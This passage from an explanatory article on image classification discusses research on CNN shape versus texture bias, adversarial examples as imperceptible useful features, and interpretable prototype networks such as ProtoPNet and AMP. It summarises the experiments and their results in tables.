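Mixed training avoided most of the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the last network was slightly better than the original at classification and clearly better at finding objects. But that network also had far more training, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the repainted pictures. Mixed training also lowered a standard measure of error on images with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to the network's reliance on shape, reasoning that noise and bad weather disturb surface patterns more than outlines.

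Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested that explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). If learning shape makes a network robust, other ways of teaching shape should also make it robust. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes with various extra pictures, including edge maps, which are line drawings that a computer extracts from photographs. All the networks had about 87% accuracy on clean photographs.

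| Additional training pictures | Answers that matched the shape, out of 100 conflicts | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps made a network rely on shape more than training on repainted photographs did, yet the network was slightly less robust than one trained with no additional pictures. The most robust network used shape fairly little. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that varied styles make a network robust and that the greater use of shape is a by-product. Like Shrestha and colleagues' random regions, their experiment separates the attractive explanation, in this case greater use of shape, from the other things that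 the training changed.

They also found that adjusting only the scale and offset values in the ordinary network's normalisation layers, with blurred pictures as training data, raised its accuracy on blurred pictures from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network already had many of the features it needed, but they had too little influence, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with birds and backgrounds.

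### Is the preference for texture real?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the elephant skin also contains colours and pieces of outline, and that it covers the background as well as the cat, which gives a CNN more evidence for "elephant" than for "cat". The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have nudged them towards judging by shape.

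Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by weakening one cue at a time. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and the networks kept.

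| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, but their experiment did not suppress texture and shape equally. By their own measures, a filter much like the one in the experiment left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle destroyed over 80% of the shape information. A larger drop in performance under shuffling therefore doesn't prove that shape matters more. Shuffling also adds false edges between the tiles.

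Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks were tested on the same pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. This network therefore depended on texture far more than people do, even if it also depended on local shape. Modern training reduced the difference without changing the architecture, which counts against the idea that convolution itself makes a network prefer texture.

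Whether the human preference for shape would improve a network depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on other kinds of image, networks for satellite pictures depended more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour. This makes sense for satellite pictures, since a field of wheat has a characteristic texture but can have any outline.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the share of a network's answers that follow shape rather than texture is a poor measure of how well it recognises either. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The share can also rise because the network has become worse at textures. They made separate pictures of pure shape and pure texture, and measured how highly each network ranked the correct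 label among all its labels. Across 32 ResNet-50s with different training, the more accurate networks tended to be better at both shape and texture. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an engineer who suppresses texture to make a network more human-like may be discarding something useful.

### Useful features that people can't see

Some useful features may have no human counterpart. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples fool a network because their slight alterations change features that predict the label in ordinary photographs but that people don't notice.

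Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and scale each feature *f* so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if the average of *y* × f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst small change δ to every image:

usefulness = E[y × f(x)]

robust usefulness = E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)]

As an invented example, suppose that an animal's shape gives the right label 90% of the time, and that each of 100 background pixels equals 0.2*y* plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each pixel alone is a weak predictor, but the noise mostly cancels out in their average, which has the right sign 97.7% of the time. The adversary can change each pixel by 0.4, less than half the standard deviation of the noise.

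| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% | 90% |
| Average of 100 pixels | 0.89 | −0.89 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

Ordinary training gives most weight to the pixels, because they predict the label better. A person would see only the shape.

To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues deliberately built a training set with wrong labels:

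1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose another label, say "cat".
2. They altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network called it a cat.
3. They stored it with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

In one version they chose the new label at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat, for example. These are the accuracies on the ordinary test photographs:

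| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every new label looks wrong to a person, so the networks must have learned from the tiny alterations. The fixed rule is a stricter test of this than random labels, because a network that learned from what people can see would learn to call dogs "cats" and would then mislabel the real dogs in the test. With random labels, the alterations may also have slightly changed features that people can see, and a later analysis found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy.

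The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. But the relabelling result still establishes that there are some useful features people can't see.

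Adversarial training can teach a network to avoid such features. It looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and then minimises the loss on the altered image. In the invented example, the network would have to ignore the 100 pixels and rely on shape, and its accuracy on unaltered images would fall from about 98% to 90%. Ilyas and colleagues prove that a similar conflict arises in a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points. They also describe a problem in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds it, so robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy.

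Earlier researchers had noticed that adversarially trained networks have more readable gradients, with structure that people can relate to the object. The two clouds of points suggest that this happens because the gradient turns towards the line between the centres of the two classes as training guards against larger changes. A person would expect that direction to matter. But the clearer heat maps come from a different network that has learned different features, so they can't explain the original network's decisions.

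If an ordinary network depends on features that people can't recognise, a post-hoc method that shows them faithfully will produce a picture that looks like noise, and a picture that looks meaningful will leave them out. Ilyas and colleagues make this criticism of the regularisers used in feature visualisation. They conclude that anyone who wants explanations that are both readable and faithful will have to change how they train the network.

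### Networks with readable parts

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also objects that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses but not what information it uses there, as with the two kinds of fox. She adds that people too readily assume an interpretable model must be less accurate.

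The first argument is strongest against an explanation meant to replace the model. A narrower claim, such as "covering the wheel changes the answer", can be completely true without describing everything the network does. The claim about accuracy is better supported for tables of data, where each column already has a meaning, than for photographs, where someone has to find meaningful features first.

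Rudin and colleagues' answer for photographs was ProtoPNet, a prototype network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, describe how such a network classifies a photograph:

1. A CNN turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of feature values F_hw at each position.
2. Each class has several prototypes p_k, which are lists of the same length. During training, the computer replaces each one with the nearest list from an actual training photograph of that class, so that a person can look at the matching patch.
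3. The network compares each prototype with every position and keeps the highest similarity.
4. A final layer takes a weighted sum of these similarities for each class.

In symbols, the score for class *c* is

S_c = Σ_k w_ck × max over (h, w) of similarity(F_hw, p_k)

Suppose a photograph of a cardinal has a similarity of 0.9 to a crest prototype and 0.7 to a red-wing prototype, and the prototypes' weights for "cardinal" are 2 and 1. Together they add (2 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.7) = 2.5 to the cardinal score. The explanation "this crest looks like that crest" describes a step the network carries out in computing the score.

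However, an ordinary CNN still produces the values in the grid. A person may see two similar crests while the network has matched their colour, or some pattern that the person can't see. Rudin's own objection to heat maps therefore also applies to prototypes. The values at one position can also depend on parts of the photograph outside the patch that the person sees. Prototypes don't make a network use the cues that people use, either. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), texture misled a network with prototypes about 73% of the time when shape and texture conflicted, compared with about 70% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The figure fell only with an additional penalty on texture.

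Jia and colleagues identify another fault, prototype collapse. A bird species may have ten prototypes meant to show its head, wing, tail and so on, but all of them end up matching the same spot. They blame the cross-entropy loss. Late in training, it pushes the feature values of all the pictures in a class towards a single average, a tendency known as neural collapse. Prototypes that follow those values end up at the same average. Earlier designs added penalties for similar prototypes, but the cross-entropy loss can overcome a penalty if its pull is strong enough.

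Jia and colleagues' own network, AMP, forces the prototypes of each class to be at right angles to one another, so they can't coincide. This guarantees that the directions differ but not that they are meaningful, since rotating the whole set would keep them at right angles. They therefore added two more penalties, one to confine each prototype to a small area and one to stop the areas from overlapping.

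They compared accuracy on 200 species of bird and 196 models of car. All the networks in this table use a ResNet-50:

| Network | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| MGProto, the best earlier prototype network on both sets | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| AMP | 88.4% | 92.0% |
| PMG, a specialised CNN without prototypes | 89.2% | 93.6% |

These results support Rudin's view that readable parts needn't reduce accuracy much. ProtoPNet did about as well as the plain CNN, and AMP did better, although the best network without prototypes was still ahead on both datasets. Telling birds or cars apart suits prototypes unusually well, because the classes share parts and differ in their details. A prototype is harder to imagine for a class such as "youth hostel".

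Jia and colleagues also removed one component of AMP at a time. Without the right angles, accuracy on birds fell from 88.4% to 85.2%. Without the penalty that confines each prototype to a small area, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0% on birds and from 92.0% to 91.1% on cars. In Colin and colleagues' study, concentrated activity was the best predictor of whether people could understand a feature, so this penalty probably makes features easier to understand, and it also improved accuracy by about one percentage point.
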